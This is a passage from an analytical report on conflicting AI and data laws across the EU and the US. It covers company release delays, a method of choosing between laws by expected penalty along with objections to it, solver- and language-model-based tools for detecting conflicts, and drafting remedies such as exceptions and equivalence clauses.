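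Apple describes a gradual opening over 18 months, while the Commission describes an exemption of at least that long. In both accounts, Siri AI would have launched before rivals had equal access, which the Commission says the DMA doesn't allow. Apple cites danger to users but doesn't name any law that forbids it to give rivals access, so the conflict was between a legal duty and Apple's own view of what is safe. Apple could perhaps have argued that the GDPR's duty to keep data secure prevented it from giving that access. But the DMA permits strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity, so the dispute would then be about how much protection is necessary.

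Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is still launching the assistant on the Mac, where other companies' software already runs with fewer restrictions. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that the DMA duty doesn't cover the Mac or the headset. This choice of devices supports Apple's claim that it held the assistant back on iPhones and iPads because of the DMA. It supports less strongly the claim that openness itself is too dangerous, though a phone arguably holds more private information than a laptop.

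Apple and the Commission held "constructive" talks on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but the feature was still missing in Europe in October. The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought that a delay of about five months was the best case, and that Apple was using it to put pressure on Brussels (Van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). Nobody outside Apple can be sure of its motive. An earlier set of Apple's AI features reached American users in October 2024 and European iPhones in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*), although the DMA had not changed between those dates.

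### Meta's missing models

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on European users' public posts. It had briefed regulators months ahead, but in June they told it to pause and then sent dozens of questions.

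Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, whose data protection law is nearly identical, because it expected quicker answers from the regulator there. This plan makes a strict legal conflict very unlikely. Meta complained that European regulators had not made clear what the law required. Axios reports that Meta also said competitors such as Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. Ireland's data protection authority, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, did not immediately respond to Axios, so there is no official denial of Meta's account.

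Withholding a model is also an odd way to address doubts about its training data. If Meta's training broke the GDPR, it did so regardless of where Meta released the model. Staying out of the EU market only avoids the rules that apply to offering the product there.

Regulators eventually gave more guidance, including the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released that April, still gave companies based in the EU no right to use the multimodal versions, though it lets Europeans use products that other companies build with them. This regional restriction exists only in the contract terms, since anyone can copy a downloaded model across a border.

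### How often do companies delay or withhold models?

Apple and Meta are prominent but not typical cases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

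The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, mostly data protection rules. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although most of the Act's duties were too recent for any effect to show. Nine other cases had ordinary causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

These attributions rest on public sources, and companies have a reason to blame the law when a product isn't ready. The count of delays is more reliable than the explanations, and it fell over time. In the first five months of 2026, companies delayed no publicly released model in either market, perhaps because regulators had explained more of what they expected. The same report also mentions a barrier on the American side, where export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable, a widely available model.

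Smaller firms withdraw with less publicity. For a 2019 study, Nicholas Martin and colleagues interviewed people in and around startups about the GDPR. They found three kinds of response that encouraged innovation and three that held it back, including abandoning a product.

### One hiring tool in three places

Suppose a company sells job-applicant scoring software to customers in the EU, Colorado and New York City. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to this software from December 2027. Colorado's new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but another law firm, Davis Polk, says that date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. New York City has enforced its Local Law 144 since July 2023.

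| | EU | Colorado | New York City | How to meet all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most tools that filter or rank applicants | Tools that "materially influence" a decision | Broadly, tools whose score outweighs every other factor | Legal advice |
| Retention | Logs for at least six months, personal data no longer than necessary | Developer's records for three years; employers have record duties too | No fixed period for applicants' data, but the employer must disclose its policy | Regional settings, and legal advice for a European vendor |
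| Notice | Tell applicants that the system is in use | Tell applicants before the decision | Tell residents ten business days ahead, and say what the tool assesses | One design |
| Explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Reasons within 30 days of a refusal, with a right to correct data and sometimes to human review | None for individual decisions | One design |
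| Audit | The provider assesses the system itself, including for bias | None | Independent bias audit every year, with a published summary | Regional settings |

For notice, the company can follow the strictest rule everywhere by writing one notice that contains everything the three laws require and sending it ten business days before the tool scores anyone. This slows hiring in Denver and Paris, so some employers may prefer a regional setting even though they don't need one.

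One explanation procedure can serve all applicants if it sends those who are rejected the main reasons, the data behind them and a way to reach a human reviewer. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) lists similar elements in its summary of duties under the state's law. Colorado allows 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The GDPR normally allows a month to answer a request, and a month starting on 1 February can be only 28 days long, so a 28-day limit meets both deadlines.

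*Retention.* Developers in Colorado must keep records for three years, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An American vendor can store each region's records separately and apply the right period to each. This is harder for a vendor based in Lyon, because the GDPR covers its handling of personal data wherever the applicants live. A Colorado duty is not a legal obligation under EU law, so the vendor would need another legal basis, probably its legitimate interests, to keep any names in those records. It could avoid most of the problem by removing the names and keeping the rest of the documentation.

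Colorado has dropped the annual impact assessments required by its first AI law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. New York's audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the auditor may not guess anyone's group. Article 4a of the EU AI Act bars the vendor from sharing ethnicity data collected under that article with an outside auditor, so the American audit should use only American data.

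The three laws use different tests for when they apply. If an employer weights the tool's score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each, New York's law applies. If the tool counts for 30% and one interview for 40%, that law may not apply, but Colorado could still decide that the tool "materially influences" the result. Byte Back (2026) reports that Colorado's August 2026 draft rules propose detailed standards for this phrase. According to Ogletree Deakins, the state also asked for comments on how to divide duties when an employer relies on a vendor's tool. A cautious company would assume that all three laws apply.

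### What do employers actually do?

Few employers seem to be that cautious. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched 391 employers' websites for the documents that New York's law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check how much weight the employer gives the tool's output.

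Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the same law. They concluded that because its definitions were unclear, auditors, vendors and employers had decided for themselves what it meant in practice, and their interpretations did not protect applicants.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. An employer whose audit shows a large racial gap would be publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Some employers have probably weighed that risk against the fine for not publishing, which is between $500 and $1,500 per violation after the first.

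### Choosing by expected penalty

When a company can't obey two conflicting laws, it can work out which one is cheaper to break. The expected penalty for breaking a law is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its likely size. For example, if one law requires a company to keep certain records and the GDPR requires it to delete them, the company can compare the expected penalty for deleting them with the expected penalty for keeping them.

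| | Chance of a penalty | Likely penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the records, breaking the GDPR | 2% | €40 million | €800,000 |
| Delete them, breaking the other law | 30% | €1 million | €300,000 |

The company deletes the records, although it is 15 times as likely to be caught deleting them as keeping them. If the other legislature tripled its fine to €3 million, the expected penalty for deletion would rise to €900,000 and the company would keep the records instead, even though nothing about them or the people in them had changed.

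The method therefore favours the authority with the largest fines. GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover and DMA fines 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches. A developer using this method would break a city rule with a $1,500 fine before either of these, even if the city rule protects people from something worse. Legislatures that want companies to follow their law when it conflicts with another have a reason to raise their fines, much as France had a reason to make disclosure to American courts a crime.

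A company that uses the maximum fine in this calculation will often get it wrong. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA, about 0.14% of its annual sales, when the limit was 10%. Small fines can also add up. Colorado's limit is $20,000 per violation, so 1,000 missing notices could cost $20 million if every applicant counts separately. A chance to fix the problem before being fined, like the 60 days in the Colorado bill as introduced, lowers that figure. Some consequences aren't financial, such as the three years in prison that the Malaysian bank's staff risked.

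The main objection is that this treats a law as a price. In 1984, the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which penalises them for doing something forbidden. Confusing the two can change behaviour. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Roughly twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time.

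Some scholars accept the comparison. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers should break economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the penalty already reflects the harm. But New York probably didn't set its fines by measuring the harm of a biased hiring tool, and the argument fails if violators are rarely caught. American corporate law also rejects the argument. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, a judge wrote that Delaware law "does not charter law breakers", even when breaking the law is profitable.

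The objection is weaker in a strict conflict, because the company has to break one of the laws and needs some way to choose. But it could choose by harm instead of cost. For example, it could lock a record away rather than delete it, since deletion is irreversible and a locked record can still be deleted later if a court orders it. The company could also tell both authorities about the conflict before acting. This gives them a chance to release it from one duty and makes it easier to argue afterwards that the breach was neither intentional nor negligent. That argument will be hard to make if the company only compared fines, especially if the comparison is disclosed in discovery.

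## Can conflicts be found before the rules take effect?

Noticing a conflict while the rules are still in draft can spare a company from having to choose which law to break, but the number of combinations makes conflicts hard to find. Forty obligations make 780 pairs, which a lawyer spending two minutes on each could check in 26 hours. Checking only pairs would miss a conflict like the one faced by the bank with the loan log, which could follow any two of its three rules but not all three. Forty obligations make 9,880 sets of three, which would take about 329 hours to check at the same speed, and 91,390 sets of four.

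### Letting software search for a way to comply

Software can avoid most of this work by checking all the rules together instead of comparing them with each other. A program called a solver searches for one course of action that satisfies every rule on the list. If it finds one, no combination of those rules conflicts in that situation.

To use a solver on the bank's rules, an encoder first turns them into statements that are either true or false. Suppose the customer has already asked the bank to hold no personal data about them. Let K mean that the bank keeps the log entry, A that the entry is unaltered, and P that it contains the customer's data. The solver then gets four statements:

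1. K (the bank must keep the entry).
2. Not (K and P) (it must not keep an entry with the customer's data in it).
3. K implies A (if it keeps the entry, it must leave it unaltered).
4. A implies P (the original entry contains the customer's data).

The fourth statement is a fact about how the bank built its log, not a law. Statement 1 makes K true, so statement 3 makes A true, and statement 4 then makes P true. Statement 2 forbids K and P from both being true, so the solver reports that the list is "unsatisfiable".

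Removing any one statement makes the rest satisfiable:

| Statement removed | A solution to the rest | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K, A and P all false | Delete the entry |
| 2 | K, A and P all true | Keep the entry intact |
| 3 | K true, A and P false | Cut the customer's data out |
| 4 | K and A true, P false | Use a log designed without personal data |

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a list of requirements that can't all be met together, but could be if any one of them were removed. A solver that returns such a list is especially useful to a drafter, because changing any requirement on it could resolve the conflict.

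The program can find such a subset among forty rules with forty runs of the solver instead of 9,880 checks. It removes each rule in turn and runs the solver on the rest. If the remaining rules still conflict, it leaves that rule out, and otherwise it puts the rule back. The rules that remain at the end are a minimal unsatisfiable subset. There may be others, so the drafter has to fix the first conflict and run the program again.

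### What the solver takes for granted

*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that when a well-tested solver reports that a set of formulas is unsatisfiable, the result is correct. But this guarantee covers the formulas, not the law, and small translation errors can change the result. If one encoder writes "log" for rule 1 and another writes "record" for rule 3, the solver treats the two terms as unrelated. It then satisfies rule 3 by keeping no "record" and finds no conflict. If an encoder instead adds the false assumption that every log contains personal data, the solver reports a conflict between rules 1 and 2 alone, which a log without personal data would avoid.

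Conditional conflicts are easy to miss in the same way. The example assumed that the customer had made a request. If the encoder writes "if the customer asks" into rule 2 and leaves the request open, the solver can set the request to false and report no conflict. The encoder has to fix every fact that the company doesn't control and run the check for each combination of them, which means 1,024 checks for ten yes-or-no facts. Withdrawal needs similar care, because a solver that is allowed to assume the bank stops lending will always return that as a way to comply. The Supreme Court argued in *Bartlett* over whether withdrawal should count, and a programmer decides the same question in one line of code, possibly without noticing.

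*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that checks encoded financial law for consistency before applying it to a company's case. If the encoded rules can't all be satisfied together, the system refines the encoding until they can. This is sensible if the conflict came from an encoding mistake, but it hides any conflict that is in the law itself.

### Why legal rules need exceptions and priorities

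Using ordinary logic to check legislation for conflicts produces too many false alarms. For example, if the GDPR's duty to erase data and the AI Act's duty to keep logs are encoded as rules without exceptions, they contradict each other whenever an applicant named in a recent log asks for erasure, even though the GDPR's exception for legal obligations already resolves the conflict.

Researchers therefore often use defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that it deals with duties and permissions, and "defeasible" that a conclusion holds unless something defeats it. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, written ">". Strict rules always apply. Defeasible rules, written with "⇒", give way to a superior rule that conflicts with them. The hiring example becomes:

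- r₁: the applicant asks for erasure ⇒ the company must erase the data
- r₂: the data is necessary for a log that the AI Act requires ⇒ the company must keep the data
- r₂ > r₁

Both rules apply to the applicant's score, and r₂ takes priority. The condition of r₂ is false for the copy of the CV that the developer included for convenience, so only r₁ applies and the company must erase that copy.

The logic also has "defeaters", which block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) uses them, along with defeasible rules, to represent exceptions and exceptions to exceptions. The GDPR's exception for legal claims works like a defeater, since it lifts the duty to erase data but doesn't oblige anyone to keep it.

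*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) shows how a legal maxim such as *lex superior* can supply the superiority relation (">") between two particular rules. If both rules apply and neither is superior, the logic draws neither conclusion. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) calls these conflicts "irresolvable", though a legislature could resolve one by adding a priority. The output is then a list of places where the law needs such a priority. The list is only reliable if the encoded priorities are correct. If an encoder writes r₂ > r₁ on a hunch, the list will omit a conflict that still exists in the law.

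### What happened when researchers encoded real laws

Most of this work concerns tax and benefits, where the law is already close to a calculation. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, lets a programmer write a general rule and its exceptions in separate places, as statutes do. *Catala* (2021) reports that the language's designers found a bug in the French government's software when they encoded the country's family benefits.

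*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) automates the search for facts that expose conflicts in such programs. In the paper's made-up example, income tax is 20%, but 10% for households with low incomes and 15% for those with three or more children. The example doesn't specify which rate applies to a low-income household with three children. The tool works out which combinations of facts lead to different parts of the law, generates a household for each, and reports a conflict when two exceptions apply at once. On the French housing benefit rules, it produced 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time. Lawyers can read these cases more easily than a page of logic. But the tool reports a conflict even when both exceptions give the same answer, so some of its reports are harmless.

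*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes another kind of harmless alarm, this one in American tax law. Section 121 of the tax code limits how much profit a couple can make from selling their home before paying tax. In the test case, a husband had owned and lived in a house for years, his new wife had lived there for one year, and they sold it because her job moved. They had to reduce the "applicable" limit, but the statute does not specify which limit that is. On one reading they can exclude $500,000, on another $375,000. The language model GPT-4o found the problem with only one of three prompting methods, while a version of the section written in the logic language Prolog detected it every time.

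That comparison makes the Prolog version look better than it should, because the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified the inconsistency and the team wrote both readings into the program. Tax regulations had also settled the matter in favour of the lower figure, so a taxpayer who looked beyond the statute faced no conflict.

Encoders can also disagree about what a law says before any solver runs. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied every admissible reading of Italy's electoral law to the votes cast in 2022, and some readings produced different parliaments. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (2023), on the EU's rules for lorry drivers' hours, acknowledges that encoders must often "disambiguate or even repair" the text. Those rules prescribe a universal time standard that no recording device in lorries uses.

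The AI Act is harder to encode than a tax code. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) encodes the Act's list of banned practices and some of its duties to fix earlier breaches. Simple deontic logic can't handle the duties to fix breaches. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to comply, and requires providers to correct those that don't. A provider whose system doesn't comply has broken the first rule and must follow the second. This is coherent, but the simplest logic derives a contradiction from it. A richer logic that separates ideal duties from actual ones handled the examples correctly, and the software could check such passages for consistency. The experiments did not yet cover exceptions, deadlines or vague terms, which are what most disputes between the AI Act and the GDPR are about.

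A solver can still reason about a vague term by treating it as an unknown. Suppose the AI Act requires a company to keep a log for at least six months, and the GDPR allows the company to keep it for no longer than "necessary", which the encoder writes as *n* months. The solver will find that the company can obey both laws exactly when *n* is at least six. It can't determine *n*, but a lawyer knows that the legal duty to keep the log makes six months necessary.

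### Can language models find contradictions by reading?

Encoding law by hand is slow, so the obvious shortcut is to give the text to a language model. The best test so far used workplace policies instead of legislation. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, define a contradiction much as the set test does, but for two clauses at a time. They planted contradictions in real documents. One collection, from a local government, had 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. Their system first picks out pairs that look suspicious, then asks a model to judge each pair, either alone or with the five clauses on either side. These are the results for GPT-5.1:

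| Documents | Planted contradictions | What the model read | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 100 | The two clauses alone | 81 | 29 |
| Local government | 100 | With surrounding clauses | 76 | 5 |
| University | 50 | The two clauses alone | 43 | 29 |
| University | 50 | With surrounding clauses | 43 | 6 |

The surrounding text removed most of the false alarms because it often contained the exception that reconciled the two clauses. In legislation, that exception may be in a different law. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which preserves the GDPR, is far from the articles on logs, so a window of five clauses would miss it.

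On the local government documents, the models tested found 82–94% of contradictions within one document but only 55–59% of those between two documents. The second figure is the relevant one for conflicts between laws. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now. Because the method checks only pairs, even a perfect model would miss the conflict among the bank's three rules.

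Planted contradictions may also be easier to find than real ones. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 earlier studies in which 87% of the conflicts were artificial. They therefore also looked for real contradictions among the system's apparent false alarms, and ran it on US Defense Department personnel policies in which they had planted nothing. They confirmed three real contradictions in the university's rules and two in the Defense Department's. In one of the Defense Department cases, two volumes differ on whether a military spouse or a laid-off employee gets a job first. A strict test would not count all five as contradictions. For example, two university policies require different forms for the same discrimination report, but a cautious employee could fill in both.

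Precision can be much lower. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) used language models to look for contradictions in ten companies' privacy policies. Human reviewers found that only 18 of the 120 results were real contradictions, and no combination of model and prompt had found all 18.

Only one of these tests compares regulators in different jurisdictions, and it is about medicines. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 pairs of American and European requirements on the same topic. Models had to classify each pair as agreement, divergence, or silence by one regulator. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got 84% right for about ten cents in total. An older technique that classifies sentence pairs got 24%. It could not label a regulator as silent, so it missed nearly all of those cases, and it also did badly on the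 other two kinds.

This is encouraging, but somebody had already matched up the pairs, which is much of the work of finding conflicts. "Diverge" also covers far more than conflict. For gene therapies, the American regulator recommends following patients for 15 years, while the European one decides case by case. A company can usually satisfy both by doing so for 15 years.

Models also have trouble with nested exceptions, such as "required unless B, unless C". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested several models on 225 scenarios. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged 7 of the 68 that involved an invented law on spacecraft, and repeated the mistake in all 70 further attempts. By April most of these errors had gone, but the model's name hadn't changed, so anyone who relied on the March result had no notice that it was out of date. All three researchers work for a company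 that is building a rule engine. The engine's perfect score means little, because it ran the same formal rules that defined the right answers.

One compromise is to have the model translate the law into a formal encoding and a solver check it. *Know Your Limits* (2026) finds that translation is then the main bottleneck, because models use inconsistent names, invent assumptions and leave out conditions. The "log" and "record" slip is an example of the first error, and the false assumption about personal data is an example of the second. So a person who knows the law still has to read the encoding.

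### Do compliance tools warn about conflicts?

Many developers will use a free website rather than a solver. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 such tools and collected 48 reports by running six invented AI systems through eight of them. Ten of the 12 tools covered banned practices and the definition of high-risk systems. Only four covered the duty to keep logs, so a developer using one of the others could finish the questionnaire without learning about this duty, which might conflict with the GDPR.

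On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". One chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as banned, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. The questionnaires generally couldn't detect contradictions among the user's own answers, let alone between two laws.

Search tools that cover many countries are better at answering questions about one jurisdiction than at comparing several. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a tool built on 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions and tests it on 50 questions. An automatic grader scored how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.92 for questions about one jurisdiction and 0.75 for comparisons. When asked to compare Egypt's AI strategy with India's, the tool found almost nothing on India, and its answer included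 that fact. Without that disclosure, the user would have been left thinking that the two strategies had no differences.

Training data for better tools has the same gap. For *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) generated 1,684 cases under the AI Act and 1,012 under the GDPR, but each case tests only one law. A model could get every case right without detecting where the two laws conflict.

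### What lawyers do better

Experts can also map the overlaps by hand, as a study for the European Parliament did for the AI Act and other digital laws. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) takes 25 conditions that make a system high-risk under the AI Act and checks whether the GDPR would also require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks to people. It finds that the GDPR would require this assessment in 22 cases and might require it in the other three. This overlap helps deployers, because the AI Act lets them reuse the analysis for their own assessment of fundamental rights.

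Such a map shows where to look, and it draws on knowledge that solvers lack: which exceptions courts read broadly, which situations come up every week, and which regulator has already announced a compromise. Its weakness is that people compare laws two at a time and don't always agree. The two people who labelled the medicine requirements, neither a qualified regulatory specialist, disagreed on 10 of the 101 pairs.

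The two methods work fairly well together. Lawyers can choose the situations worth testing and agree on one name for each thing, and the solver can then check all the rules at once. The lawyers can then decide whether a court would reconcile the few rules it returns. For a short bill, reading is enough. Forman, Glasser and Aibel saw the problem with the Illinois interview law without software before the governor signed it, but the 30-day deadline still took effect.

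## How can lawmakers avoid rules that nobody can satisfy together?

Illinois could have prevented its video interview conflict by adding "unless another law requires the employer to keep it longer" to the duty to delete an applicant's video within 30 days. Employers could then have kept the video for the year that federal law requires before deleting it. Lawmakers can also use other methods, depending on whether two laws contradict or only repeat each other.

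### What two studies of EU law found

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee, concluded that many of the duties in these laws are reasonable in isolation, but that the results are often "duplicative, inconsistent or unclear" when several laws apply to the same company. The table sorts the study's main findings by type.

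| Finding | Laws involved | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Two impact assessments for one system, with different scopes and supervisors | AI Act and GDPR | Duplication |
| Two risk assessments for a very large platform that offers a general-purpose model | AI Act and DSA | Duplication |
| Overlapping incident reports | AI Act and NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for essential services | Duplication |
| Two sets of security requirements, only partly aligned | AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products | Duplication, with some uncertainty |
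| No clear way to correct or erase personal data embedded in a model | AI Act and GDPR | Gap |

Duplicate requirements cost money, and Graux and colleagues expect small companies to suffer more than multinationals. But a company can still comply by writing two reports. Erasing data from a model comes closest to a strict conflict, but the main obstacle is technical, since the AI Act doesn't forbid erasure.

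The law professor Philipp Hacker studied the AI Act alongside other digital laws and the rules for finance, healthcare and cars. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation that commissioned the study, summarised it in *Implementation of the AI Act*. The summary gives banking as an example of good alignment, because banks that follow EU guidelines on internal organisation already meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. In healthcare, it warns that "contradictory requirements" and limited approval capacity could slow the spread of AI for diagnosing cancer or drafting medical reports. It doesn't name two medical rules that contradict each other, and more staff could solve the capacity shortage without any change in the law.

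Both studies therefore mostly describe duplication and uncertainty. Lawmakers can reduce duplication by accepting one document for two purposes, and they can reduce uncertainty by explaining the rules. When two rules strictly conflict, lawmakers have to change one or decide which takes priority.

### Stating which rule gives way

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act resolve one overlap more clearly than the Act's savings clause for the GDPR, which leaves some questions open. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device and also appear on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and each category has its own procedure for proving compliance. The amendments require the provider to follow the procedure in the medical device law. This rule covers one specific overlap, and nobody has to weigh the two procedures against each other. But drafters can write such rules only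 for overlaps they have noticed.

EU lawmakers removed most of the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machines. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can then find all their safety duties in one place. But if the Commission is late, these machines will have no binding requirements written specifically for high-risk AI.

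### Writing a narrow exception

The exceptions for bias testing in the EU and for authorised testers in Britain each permit something that another rule forbids. But an exception can also set a condition that is hard to meet, as a newer one in the EU does. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general-purpose image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, these safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output, which is hard for a provider to demonstrate without trying to produce some.

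The ban therefore doesn't apply where national law provides a defence, and the preamble says that this includes testing whether a system complies. But the AI Act doesn't create the defence, so in a country whose criminal law has none for testers, a developer required to show that its safeguards work would risk prosecution for testing them in the most direct way. It could still rely on indirect evidence, such as tests with lawful images, so the two laws are not quite in strict conflict.

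An exception works best in the law that contains the prohibition. Britain put its planned defence for testers into its criminal law, while the EU put its exception into the AI Act and left the criminal law to each country.

### Sharing definitions

The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of personal data, so a log entry that counts as personal data under one law also counts under the other. Colorado and New York City don't share a definition for hiring tools, so an employer can fall under one law and not the other by changing how much weight it gives a score.

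Borrowing a definition has a drawback, because changing it in one law changes it in both. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. This would have narrowed the meaning of personal data in the AI Act without amending that Act. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the change after data protection authorities objected.

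### Accepting another authority's standard

Lawmakers can write an equivalence clause, which treats compliance with one authority's rule as compliance with another's. For example, an AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The 2026 amendments added a broader clause, Article 2(13), for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because a product law already protects people at least as well. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decision, normally within three months.

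Three American states have similar clauses in their laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. These are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three clauses work in the same way:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. In California, this is the Office of Emergency Services.
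2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead of the state's files a declaration to that effect.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet it breaks state law.

In California and New York, the clause covers only reports of critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. Illinois also applies it to the developer's safety framework, which describes how the developer manages serious risks, and to independent audits. A developer that passes an equivalent federal audit could therefore avoid a second one for Illinois.

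Each state decides whether to accept a federal standard in place of its own, so some states may accept a standard that others reject. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. If a federal agency required reports within 10 days, California could accept the federal rule because it is stricter, but New York probably could not. A developer would then report to both the federal agency and New York.

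These clauses have had little effect so far because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that the states could designate. Morrison Foerster suggests they may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts the state laws. The clauses would not protect a state law from an express preemption clause.

Equivalence clauses handle duplicate requirements much better than contradictory ones. Suppose a federal secrecy law barred a developer from disclosing details that California requires in an incident report. The secrecy law would not be an equivalent reporting standard, so California couldn't designate it as one, and a court would have to resolve the conflict under ordinary preemption rules.

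### One document for several authorities

Companies also save work if several authorities accept the same document. Deployers can already reuse their GDPR impact assessment for the one the AI Act requires, and Roccia reports that forthcoming EU guidelines could let one document cover both.

Incident reports are harder to combine. If hackers steal patients' records from a hospital's AI system, the hospital may have to send an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and a notification within 72 hours under the GDPR. It can meet both deadlines, but it has to satisfy two authorities during an emergency. The Commission has proposed a single EU portal based on "report once, share many", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states would prefer a portal in each country, which would help a French hospital but do less for a company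 that operates in all 27.

A shared portal does not merge the underlying duties, so a company must still fill in several forms if each law requires different information. Authorities may also lack permission to share what they receive. AZOP's *DMA and GDPR*, a page from Croatia's data protection authority, notes that in July 2026 the EDPB called for a clear legal basis for sharing information between regulators. Companies may be less frank in a report if they know several regulators will read it, so lawmakers have a reason to limit how each regulator can use it.

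### Joint guidance

Regulators can reduce a tension without changing the law by publishing a common interpretation. The Commission and the EDPB first did this together for the DMA and the GDPR, endorsing draft guidelines in October 2025 (EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025)). According to CADE's *EU seeks public input*, they had started work in September 2024 and planned to finish in 2026. The guidelines are meant to align how authorities apply the two laws. Because guidance doesn't change the law, it can't remove a strict conflict. A court can also reject the interpretation.

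Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR have taken longer than planned. In November 2025, the EU's data protection supervisor expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, the Commission said it would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the AI Act and expected to publish a draft within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). The amendments took effect in July, but the Commission and the European Data Protection Board do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

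According to Roccia, the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessment and accountability as well as bias detection, and will include concrete examples. They could be useful even if they arrive late, because most duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. But companies are already designing those systems, and leaving personal data out of a log is cheaper than removing it later.

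The EDPB's separate guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR took a year to go from first draft to final version. In the public consultation on that draft, the authorities that responded wanted above all legal certainty, no conflicting enforcement and practical cooperation.

### Making regulators cooperate

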